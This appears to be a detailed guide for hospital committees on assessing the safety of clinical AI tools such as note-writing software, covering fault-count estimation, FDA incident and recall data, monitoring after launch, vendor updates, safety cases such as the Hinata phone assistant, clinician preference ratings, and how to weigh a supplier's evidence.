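Ecologists count fish with a method that also offers a more formal way to estimate unseen faults. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For a note-writing tool, two reviewers can independently read the same transcripts and notes and list the faults they find. The overlap between their lists can then be used to estimate how many faults both missed.

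Suppose Anna finds 20 faults and Ben finds 15, and six faults are on both lists. Anna found six of Ben's 15, or 40 per cent. If she is equally good at finding the faults Ben missed, her 20 faults are 40 per cent of the total, which must be 50. In general:

Estimated total = (Anna's faults × Ben's faults) ÷ faults found by both = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different faults, which leaves 21 of the estimated 50 still to be found. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. With seven shared faults instead of six, the estimated total would be 43, and with five it would be 60.

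It also assumes that finding a fault doesn't make Ben more or less likely to find the same one as Anna. In practice some faults are much easier to see than others. Most reviewers will spot a wrong drug name, and few will notice that a rash is missing. Suppose a set of notes has 100 faults of two kinds:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults present | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Chance that a given reviewer finds each one | 80% | 5% | |
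| Found by each reviewer, on average | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by both, on average | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31 faults in total. The reviewers have found 27 between them, so the committee would think only about four remained. In fact 73 remain, nearly all of them subtle.

Two reviewers with the same training and checklist, or two LLM judges built on the same model, will tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. The committee should treat an estimate from such similar reviewers as a minimum. A pharmacist and a GP would make a better pair, but if each looks only for faults in their own field, too few of their findings will overlap and the estimate will be too high.

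The method also covers only faults in the material the reviewers read, and it does not indicate how severe the unseen ones are. It is still worth the modest effort, because a supplier's report of "29 faults found, 29 fixed" suggests that none remain, and a second reviewer can show within a day or two that this is probably wrong.

### What American reports on AI devices contain

The largest public incident log for medical devices is MAUDE, an FDA database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events, while clinicians and patients can report them voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

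Two products accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63 per cent. One identifies microbes from laboratory samples and the other is a home blood glucose monitor. (The study also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but in its table the four largest product categories account for only 82 per cent.) Babic and colleagues point out that these two manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. Nobody can check this from the database, because it does not record how often people used each device.

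Many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32 per cent had no date and 30 per cent did not give the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22 per cent lacked the date and 13 per cent the occupation. The manufacturer of the glucose monitor said it had repeatedly tried to contact users who never replied.

The categories can also mislead a committee that counts deaths and injuries without reading the reports. The database records two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor. One turned out to be unrelated to the device, and in the other the family gave no indication that the device was involved. An entry under "injury" concerns a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

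A small number of reports can be more worrying than a large one. Many of the 275 reports on the glucose monitor resulted from user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Babic and colleagues also point out that no single report can reveal bad calibration. If a model gives a patient an 80 per cent risk of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model hasn't clearly malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Someone has to compare all the predictions with the outcomes, and keeping an incident log doesn't lead anyone to do so.

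Other countries' records are no clearer. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, looked at 20 regulatory databases and found that most did not label devices as using AI. They compare searching for safety problems to driving in fog, where one can see "enough not to hit a truck" but misses less obvious objects. Note-writing tools that aren't legally medical devices may not appear in such databases.

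### How many AI devices manufacturers recall, and when

A recall is a remediation entry that the public can see. Two teams counted recalls of AI devices on the FDA's list in 2024:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within 12 months of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |

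Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the recall database in November 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed devices up to the end of August. Three more months and 47 more devices seem unlikely to explain the whole difference in recall counts, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently. Recall counts can therefore depend on the team's method, even though recalls are formal events in a public database.

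Lee and colleagues found 182 recall events among the 60 devices, but they counted a recall once for every device it covered. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

The 43 per cent figure exaggerates how early recalls come, because many devices on the list were too new to have had a late one. A better guide is the share of devices that had never been recalled, which was 96.6 per cent after one year, 93.5 per cent after three and 91.8 per cent after five. About 3.4 per cent of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6 per cent a year over the next two and less than 1 per cent a year after that. The first year still seems to be the worst, so a hospital that buys a new product should watch it most closely then.

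A clean recall record also proves little. More than nine in ten devices go three years without a recall, so having none does not set a supplier apart. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so their figures may miss dangerous faults that a company found and fixed in a routine update.

Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Their devices may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to find faults. The recall data don't include the amount of use, so they can't show which explanation is right. The link between recalls and missing clinical validation is more useful to a buyer. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting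 for company type, clearance period and specialty.

Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they matched records by name and may have missed some. About half of the devices apparently had a fault serious enough for a recall but no earlier entry in these public logs.

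Vague entries may be a warning sign. Of 18 devices with a report coded as "insufficient information", nine were recalled, compared with 34 of the other 885. The estimate adjusted for other factors is very uncertain, and the researchers apparently did not check that the reports came before the recalls. Still, a committee that sees "cause unknown, closed" several times in a supplier's log has good reason to ask about those entries first.

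### Monitoring after launch

People miss so many faults that a hospital has to look for them itself as well as collect reports. It can check a random sample of outputs each month or compare predictions with outcomes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between the developer, which tracks the system's stability and changes in its performance, and the hospital, which checks whether staff can use the system safely.

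There is little research on how well monitoring works. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources on monitoring methods. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, a third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which covered tools in live use. Most of the direct evidence came from rich countries and from radiology. The same review found that monitoring led to action more often when someone had the authority and a procedure to correct the problems it revealed.

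*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that none of 12 deployment studies described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The article does not name the review it summarises, and no published review with this result has been found, so a committee should not rely on the number. Even if the number is correct, it does not justify the title, because a study can leave out oversight that the hospital had in place. Some hospitals, such as MedStar and Duke, have at least a reporting system.

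A committee can judge a supplier's monitoring by what has changed because of it. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach, lists the signs of a working process: clinicians' findings lead to new alert thresholds and different responses from the AI, and the automated checks increasingly agree with the clinicians. It warns that occasional review by clinicians will miss important failures, but reviewing every message would exhaust them. A supplier that has held monthly reviews for a year and changed nothing either has a remarkably good product or isn't acting on what the reviews find.

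### When the vendor changes the model

Each log entry describes one version of the software. Vendors update models on their own schedules, as *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* points out, so the system in use months after launch may differ from the one the hospital reviewed. Danielle Bitterman, a Harvard radiation oncologist, warned an FDA committee in *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (2024) that the system can change without users knowing.

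In the allergy example, the fix was a sentence in the tool's instructions. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the new one may respond differently to that sentence and start omitting allergies again, while the log still shows the fault as closed. The hospital's estimate of one omission in 50 would also be out of date. New instructions can have the same effect, as the CREOLA study showed.

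The hospital should therefore record the version number with each entry and require the vendor to announce updates in advance. Before an update goes live, someone should rerun the cases behind every serious fault marked as closed, along with a fresh sample of cases. Bitterman recommends regular checks on "locked, up-to-date datasets". A locked set of cases lets the hospital compare versions fairly, but the hospital has to add new cases from time to time because patients and treatments change.

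Most hospitals don't have enough staff to fully review every minor update, so it helps to agree in advance which test results will block an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends setting the test criteria beforehand, documenting the approval and keeping a way to return to the previous version. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes preset triggers for suspending, revalidating or retiring a tool. For the note-writing tool, a trigger might be leaving out more than two allergies in 300 test consultations.

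American regulation has a formal version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. A manufacturer applying to market a device can also submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed methods and the results meet the agreed criteria. For example, a sepsis model's plan might allow retraining on data from recent patients as long as sensitivity and specificity on a defined test set stay above stated minimums. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

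The plan is better than leaving each update to the manufacturer's discretion, because the manufacturer has to commit to a pass mark before it sees the results. But the plan covers only regulated devices, which excludes many note-writing tools. It also suits narrow, foreseeable changes, and a manufacturer would presumably struggle to describe in advance the effects of switching to another company's new language model. The tests are also the manufacturer's own, and an update can meet every criterion in the plan and still perform worse on one hospital's patients. The hospital therefore has to repeat its local tests even when the FDA has agreed to the change.

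## How a direct safety judgement is made, and how it fails

A direct safety judgement starts from the harms a tool could cause, so a committee can make one before anything has gone wrong, whereas incident and remediation logs depend on somebody noticing a fault.

A telephone assistant used at several NHS trusts shows how this works. Aftab (2025) gives it the pseudonym Hinata in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York. Hinata phones patients after cataract surgery, a job that nurses or optometrists would otherwise do. It asks about five symptoms: redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights. Software sorts each reply into one of a fixed set of meanings, and at the end of the call Hinata decides whether the hospital should see the patient again.

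### From the setting to the hazards

The assessors first describe who will use the tool, for which patients, and what happens before and after. Written procedures are a poor guide to this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care, where the rules require nurses to have a written prescription before they start an infusion. In an emergency, a nurse may start on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the rules but delay urgent treatment. The assessors would probably learn about the nurses' practice only by watching them or talking to them.

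For Hinata, Aftab drew a diagram of how information travels from the patient's voice to the referral decision, including the dashboard where a clinical supervisor reviews calls. Aftab then applied guide words to each step, much as the developers of MATRIX did, and took part in workshops with the development team. Some of the results were:

| Guide word | Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
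| Wrong value | Software classifies a reply | It mistakes the patient's meaning and makes the wrong decision |
| Omission | Supervisor reviews the call | The supervisor enters nothing |
| Early | Supervisor reviews the call | The supervisor decides before the summary is ready |
| Late | The conversation reaches the next stage | The referral is delayed |

The next step is to trace each failure to a possible harm. The analysis identified four hazards: Hinata could fail to refer a patient who needs care, refer one who doesn't, refer one too late, or mistake one patient for another. Workshop participants rated a failure to refer as major, because a patient whose retinal detachment is missed can lose much of their sight. They rated a needless referral as minor and considered all four hazards unlikely.

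### What the model's scores had missed

Two of the four main causes that Aftab identified are mistakes by the supervisor, who may enter a wrong or premature decision or delay a referral. A patient could lose sight because of such a mistake even if the software had interpreted every word correctly, so no accuracy test of the language software would reveal the mistake.

One of Aftab's earlier prototypes, a symptom checker, gives a more direct comparison. It did reasonably well when it classified single sentences but made far more mistakes in whole conversations. In one test, the user typed "1" for abdominal pain and the software asked about flashing lights. In another, the user asked to check flashing lights and the software recorded that the user had them. Aftab had trained this prototype on only 15 to 20 examples of each meaning and designed the conversations to expose its weaknesses, so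 its error rate is weak evidence about commercial products. The conversation test was also a measurement, and thinking about hazards helped to show that it was worth making.

Another prototype calculates a daily insulin dose for women with diabetes in pregnancy:

Daily insulin = weight in kilograms × k

In the last three months of pregnancy, *k* is 0.9, so a 70-kilogram woman should get 63 units. If she gives her weight in pounds, 154, and the software treats this as kilograms, it recommends 139 units, more than twice the correct dose. Aftab found this danger by asking what the software might receive "other than" the expected answer.

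A test of whether the software picked out the number 154 would count this as a success. A check for impossible weights might also miss the error, because some people weigh 154 kilograms. Aftab recommends that the software ask for kilograms and confirm the answer. The confirmation has to include the unit, because the woman would agree if asked only whether she had said 154.

### Claim, argument and evidence

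Each hazard leads to requirements. Hinata has to confirm important answers with the patient, use a fallback when its confidence is low, and show the supervisor what the patient said. The software also has to recognise at least 90 per cent of critical replies, such as those reporting a warning symptom. Performance scores can therefore contribute to a safety judgement as evidence that the tool meets a particular requirement.

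A safety case connects that evidence to a conclusion. For Hinata's most serious hazard, the parts are:

- **Claim:** the risk that Hinata fails to refer a patient who needs care is acceptably low.
- **Argument:** a symptom could get lost when the software transcribes, interprets or acts on a reply, or when it answers the patient, and there are adequate safeguards at each stage.
- **Evidence:** test results for the software, records of its training data, and checks on the safeguards.

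A supplier that sends only test results has left out the argument that the software is safe. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients report a warning symptom and the software recognises 90 per cent of them, missing four. If reading the answers back to the patient catches three of those, one is still missed. The 90 per cent figure comes from a test, but the conclusion that only one patient is missed depends just as much on the read-back, which also needs to be tested with elderly patients on the phone.

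The York group's BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") places such claims in a larger structure. An ethical argument at the top covers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep enough control over decisions. Below it, a system argument covers the software together with its users and surroundings, both within its intended use and outside it. A model argument at the bottom covers the training data and performance. A developer's tests of a general-purpose language model belong to the model argument, so others have to supply most of the structure.

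Concerns at one level should change the work at another. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinicians worry that it will recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, so engineers can penalise that recommendation during training.

The structure also includes confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the safety case itself. For example, the assessors should explain why they believe their list of hazards is complete. Without this, a claim that they have controlled every hazard covers only the hazards they thought of.

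### Gaps in Hinata's safety case

Hinata's safety case has gaps. Workshop participants rated a missed referral as unlikely partly because human review was "mandatory". But reviewers check a call only when the software's confidence is low or the call is part of a routine sample. If the software misinterprets a patient with high confidence, probably nobody will review the call. Aftab's symptom checker had made several confident mistakes of this kind, and the thesis warns that a confidence threshold is not a reliable safeguard.

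The detailed analysis attributes late referrals to the network or an interface fault, while the summary attributes them to the supervisor. The analysis also recommends a warning when a supervisor has entered nothing, but this is not among the four system requirements. The two requirements listed against late referral (clear, grammatical speech and a fallback for uncertain replies) would not make a slow supervisor act.

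On the NHS risk matrix that Aftab uses, an unlikely but major harm is "undesirable" and acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical. A time limit for supervisors seems a practical way to reduce it, so the risk does not seem acceptable without one.

Three people, one of whom had helped design Hinata, evaluated the finished work and agreed that the hazards were realistic. Aftab acknowledges that the study had few interviews and did not include patients, who might have raised quite different problems, such as not hearing the questions.

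An outsider can find these gaps by comparing the tables because Aftab wrote the reasoning down. This would not have been possible if the thesis had given only an accuracy figure.

### When clinicians say which answer they prefer

Asking doctors which of two products they prefer is different from asking them whether each is safe. MOOVE, a clinician-led evaluation platform, collects both kinds of answer. Clinicians compare two replies to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. They choose the better one and rate each from −2 to +2 on criteria that include harmlessness and accuracy. A negative rating means a clinically meaningful failure.

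Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, analysed 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. They found that models could win many comparisons and still fail often on safety. Their later paper, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, extends this to 26,804 preferences. For about 5,160 of them, it compares each clinician's preference with the same clinician's harmlessness ratings:

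| Harmlessness rating of the preferred answer | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54% |
| The same | 42% |
| Lower | 4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46 per cent of preferences, the preferred answer was not rated safer, but in nearly all of those cases the two safety ratings were tied. When the ratings differed, clinicians preferred the answer they considered safer about 93 per cent of the time (54 ÷ 58), although liking an answer may have made them rate its safety more generously.

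The bigger weakness is that a preference only compares one answer with another. If both are bad, one can still win, and the vote does not show that both were bad. Bad answers can be common. On questions about heart tracings, clinicians found 89.9 per cent of 1,226 answers harmful or inaccurate.

The preference ranking of models is a poor guide to safety for the same reason. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings, compared with 7.2 per cent for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models with published figures, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures works out at about −0.06, which is close to zero. A chart in the paper gives −0.61, but the paper's table does not support that figure. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures cannot show which is safest.

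Elhassan and colleagues also report that "surface" features explained preferences slightly better than safety ratings did. However, they count completeness as a surface feature, along with length and clarity. An answer that omits an urgent test is both incomplete and dangerous, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Clinicians who prefer complete answers may well therefore be thinking about safety.

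### Where rules beat experts

Even when experts answer the right question, a formula may be more accurate. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, simple statistical rules did at least as well as trained clinicians. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found the rules about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Rules were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent.

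Rules have the advantage of giving the same answer to the same facts every time, and they can weight each fact according to past outcomes. A doctor may judge identical cases differently on different days, and often never learns how a prediction turned out. Consistency alone accounts for much of the rules' advantage. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even rules giving every fact equal weight often predicted better than experts.

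A committee should therefore count whenever it can. Running a sepsis model silently for a month (on live data, without showing staff the alerts) will give a better estimate of how many alerts it will produce than the committee's most experienced consultant can.

With a new tool, however, there are too few cases of rare harm to build a prediction rule from. Suppose a note-writing tool severely harms one patient per 20,000 notes, and researchers want to predict this harm from five risk factors. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten harmful cases per factor, so they would need at least 50 cases, or about a million notes. By then, the tool would have severely harmed 50 patients, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

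The experts may still be wrong. They have not seen the harm either, so when they call it "unlikely" they may be doing little more than guessing. Meehl's evidence is a reason to distrust their judgement, especially when nobody has tested their earlier estimates.

Experts do know how things work on the ward, for instance that no pharmacist is there at weekends. Meehl accepted that this kind of knowledge can justify overruling a rule. If a rule predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people tend to think they have found such an exception more often than they have.

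A committee can get some of the consistency of a rule without outcome data. Each member rates every hazard alone, on the same written scale, before the group discusses them. The chair averages the ratings, and anyone who wants to depart from the average has to write down why. This reduces the influence of the most confident speaker, though it can't correct a mistake that all the members share.

### The Nimrod safety case

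On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaked fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had recently been judged safe in a safety case.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer and later a judge, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarises the findings. The RAF's side had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few people there knew the document existed. The safety case was signed off during a slide presentation, although about 40 per cent of the risks had still not been properly closed or mitigated, including the one that killed the crew.

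The review calls the work a "tick-box" exercise, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Some NHS safety officers make a similar argument about software that has long been used without trouble.

Haddon-Cave found the same faults in other military safety cases. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the conclusions were right. A hospital that copies another's safety case and changes a few words makes the same mistake.

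Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and writing them in-house with a major role for front-line staff. His review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. That is plausible, because fuel lines ran close to very hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression. But defenders of any method can blame its failures on people who used it badly, and we can't tell from one accident how often competent teams would also miss a fatal hazard.

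### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote a leading criticism of safety cases, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and discount the rest. This is confirmation bias, and competence alone may not solve it. The regulator may then start thinking the same way instead of acting as an adversary, according to a summary of her view in The System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014).

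In the same exchange, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why this bias did not cripple civil aviation, where engineers approve designs on the American regulator's behalf. His question looks less persuasive since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, after which investigators criticised the regulator for delegating so much of the checking to Boeing. But American aircraft approval does not rest on safety cases in the British sense, so the bias is not unique to safety cases, and it also affects suppliers choosing which benchmark to publish.

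Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject some of the criticism because the critics assume that people write safety cases only at the end of development. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. There are three main ways to reduce it.

Someone who did not write the safety case should try to find flaws in it. This person should visit the clinic and list the hazards before reading the document, because a reader who sees its list first will tend to think of similar hazards. Many trusts have only one safety officer, who can't independently challenge her own work, but two neighbouring trusts could review each other's safety cases.

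The safety case for Aftab's insulin prototype includes the claim that the software manages its own uncertainty, so that it doesn't act on a confident misunderstanding. There was no evidence for this, so Aftab marked the claim as undeveloped, which lets readers see the gap immediately. A safety case with no undeveloped claims is more reassuring but may overstate the evidence.

**Conditions that would overturn the claim.** The committee should decide before launch what would change its mind. For Hinata, with invented thresholds, the record might look like this:

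| Claim | Doubt | What would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch symptoms that the software misses | They may never see calls where it was confident | One missed warning symptom in 200 randomly chosen confident calls |
| Supervisors refer patients in time | They have no time limit | One urgent referral that waits more than a day |
| Patients understand the questions | No patients took part in the evaluation | More than two out of 40 patients misunderstand a question in a trial |

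Hinata already has one condition of this kind. Its developers should retrain the model at least every quarter, or when its accuracy in live use falls by more than 3 per cent. This protects the model's score, but it would not reveal that patients were waiting too long for a supervisor.

All three measures take time, and there is little proof that they make patients safer. Someone who asks suppliers for evidence that their products work can fairly ask safety engineers for evidence that their methods work. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence is lacking even for safety cases. Industries have used safety cases largely because the approach seems sensible, beginning with British nuclear operators, who adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire.

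### Is an explanation evidence of safety?

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations of a model's predictions to the safety documents that NHS organisations already produce. The proposal has five checkpoints, from the first list of hazards to monitoring after launch. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, illustrates it with a simulated sepsis warning system. The proposal is conceptual, so it does not show whether the additions would prevent harm.

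One of the suggested techniques is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that the model used:

Prediction = average prediction + the sum of each fact's contribution

Suppose a sepsis model predicts an average risk of 3 per cent, but a risk of 24 per cent for one patient. SHAP might attribute 9 of the extra 21 percentage points to a blood test, 7 to a fast heart rate and 5 to an order for antibiotics. These contributions add up to 21 points whether or not the patient has sepsis, so SHAP can describe how the model reached its prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

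Explanations are more useful for finding hazards. In this example, the antibiotic order should worry the committee, because it suggests that the model partly repeats what the doctors already suspect. Researchers needed a large study to find that problem in Epic's first sepsis model, and a list of contributions might have pointed to it sooner. A change in the contributions could also be a sign that a hospital's patients or records have changed. Gigiu suggests tracking the contributions after launch.

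An explanation is much harder to use as evidence that a hazard is under control. A supplier might claim that doctors will reject wrong predictions because they can see the reasons for them. The hospital could test this by giving doctors a set of cases with some wrong predictions, showing the explanations to half of the doctors, and counting how many errors each group catches. A plausible explanation could easily make doctors trust a wrong prediction more. If the group with explanations catches fewer errors, the explanations are a hazard and can't be counted as a safeguard.

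A language model's written reasons may not match how it reached its answer, so they are weaker evidence than a test of what it does when someone changes the facts.

### What a score cannot decide

Participants in Hinata's workshops had to decide which harms mattered most, and they rated a missed referral as major and a needless one as minor. Most people would probably agree, but those ratings did not come from test results. An 85-year-old who spends a frightened day travelling to hospital for a needless referral might not consider it minor, and no patients helped to assess the hazards.

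Someone also has to decide whether the risk is fairly shared. Under the BIG argument, no group may bear the risk without getting any of the benefit. Hinata saves nurses' time, which may help all the hospital's patients, but it is more likely to misunderstand people with poor hearing or strong accents. Even if the software recognised 90 per cent of warning symptoms overall, most of those it missed could be in these patients. A committee could decide that nurses should keep phoning them, even though this would save less of the nurses' time.

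Finally, someone must be accountable for the decision. A medical director interviewed for Aftab's thesis valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that helps a board to be sure it has reduced the risks as far as it can. A board can reasonably want that, but a document can protect the board without protecting patients. The person who accepts the risk should know the recorded doubts and have the authority to switch Hinata off, and there should be enough nurses to make the next morning's calls if that happens.

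## How to weigh the evidence together

By the time a committee meets, it usually has a list of hazards and a folder of documents from the supplier. It is safer to take one serious hazard at a time and look for the evidence about it than to read through the folder and form an overall impression. A committee that starts from the folder might overlook a danger that none of the documents cover.

### Five questions to ask of every item

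For each serious hazard, the committee goes through the folder and asks of every item:

- Does it bear on this hazard? A score for the wording of notes has no bearing on whether they go into the right patient's record.
- Does it match this setting and this version of the software? Results from quiet cardiology consultations may not apply to a crowded emergency department.
- Could it have detected the failure? A reviewer who reads only the finished notes cannot find an allergy that the tool left out.
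- Who produced it? A supplier can often choose the cases, the definitions and which results to publish.
- What result would have counted against the tool? If nobody can name one, the exercise was a demonstration.

The committee should give a piece of evidence no weight for a hazard if it is irrelevant to that hazard or could not have detected it, even if it is good evidence about something else. A different setting or a supplier's commercial interest is a reason to give evidence less weight, but not necessarily to ignore it.

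Good results can become outdated as software changes, just as bad ones can, but people tend to bring up the software version when a result is bad. After Ontario's Auditor General reported errors by note-writing tools, the consultant Will Falk objected that better systems had since appeared, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). That is a fair point, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also records that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

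### Why strong evidence cannot fill a gap

Suppose a committee marks the evidence on five hazards out of 10, and a tool gets four tens and a zero. Its average is 8, the same as for a tool with fairly good evidence on all five. But the zero may be for filing notes under the wrong patient, and that danger is no smaller because the tool spells drug names correctly. The harms from separate hazards add up:

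Total expected harm = harm from hazard 1 + harm from hazard 2 + … + harm from hazard 5

Good evidence can show that one of these terms is small, but it doesn't change the others. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) therefore warn against averaging strong and weak evidence into a single risk score. A buyer can easily make this mistake. In Ontario's points table, points for having a local office could make up for points lost to inaccurate notes.

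A committee can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose a clean test is three times as likely with a safe tool as with an unsafe one. Three independent clean tests would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely, which is strong evidence. But if a supplier runs one test and produces an accuracy score, a set of transcripts and a list of fixed faults from it, the evidence is still only three times as likely with a safe tool. To check whether documents come from the same test, the committee can ask for the date, the software version and the list of consultations behind each one.

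### An invented submission

A hospital wants a note-writing tool for its outpatient clinics, which produce 50,000 notes a year. The supplier reports 98.5 per cent accuracy. It also sends 200 transcripts with their notes, in which its reviewers found no serious omissions, and a log of 40 faults, all closed. The committee compares these with four of its hazards:

| Hazard | 98.5% accuracy | 200 clean transcripts | 40 closed faults |
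|---|---|---|---|
| The draft omits an allergy or another vital fact | Relevant only if the test counted omissions | Relevant | Relevant to the faults someone noticed |
| The draft names the wrong drug | Probably relevant | Relevant if reviewers also checked for this | Relevant to the faults someone noticed |
| The note goes into the wrong patient's record | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence, unless someone reported a case |
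| The doctor signs without reading | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The committee first needs to know what the supplier's accuracy score counts. In the CREOLA study, about 98.5 per cent of note sentences had no hallucinations, but there were still 42 hallucinations per 100 notes, not counting omissions. Until the supplier defines its score, the committee can conclude only that the tool probably isn't very bad. Mukundan and colleagues would want an institution to reformulate or withdraw a claim this vague before anyone relies on it.

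**The transcripts.** These are the best evidence in the folder. By the rule of three, 200 clean checks are compatible with a serious omission in up to 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 per cent, of drafts. (It is a coincidence that this and the accuracy score add up to 100.) The calculation for a year is:

50,000 × 0.015 = 750 drafts with a serious omission

750 × (1 − 0.70) = 225 signed notes, if doctors catch 70 per cent

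The true number could be far lower, even zero, but a committee that approved the tool on this evidence alone would have to be willing to accept 225.

Even that limit is reliable only if the supplier chose the transcripts at random and its reviewers missed nothing. If they catch 80 per cent of serious omissions, the limit rises to about 1.9 per cent of drafts and 281 signed notes. The committee should also ask how the reviewers defined "serious". Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, in which 47 per cent had clinically relevant omissions, though the average potential harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model and was summarising records, not conversations, but the reviewers may still have found no serious omissions in 200 notes because they defined "serious" narrowly.

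The log of closed faults shows that somebody looked for faults and acted on them, but the number that remain is still unknown. The log can also help the committee plan the next test. If 15 of the 40 entries concern allergies, for example, that test should include many allergy cases.

The committee should then ask whether the engineers used the same 200 consultations to find and fix those faults. If they did, the transcripts may be clean because the engineers kept changing the software until no faults appeared in them. The 1.5 per cent limit would then have no basis, and the whole folder would amount to one test that the supplier had already used to improve the product.

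### If doctors catch fewer omissions

None of the supplier's documents supports the assumption that doctors catch 70 per cent, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of omissions that doctors catch | Signed notes with a serious omission, per year |
|---|---|
| 90% | up to 75 |
| 70% | up to 225 |
| 50% | up to 375 |
| 25% | up to about 560 |

A fall in the catch rate from 70 to 50 per cent increases uncaught omissions as much as a rise in the tool's omission rate from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent.

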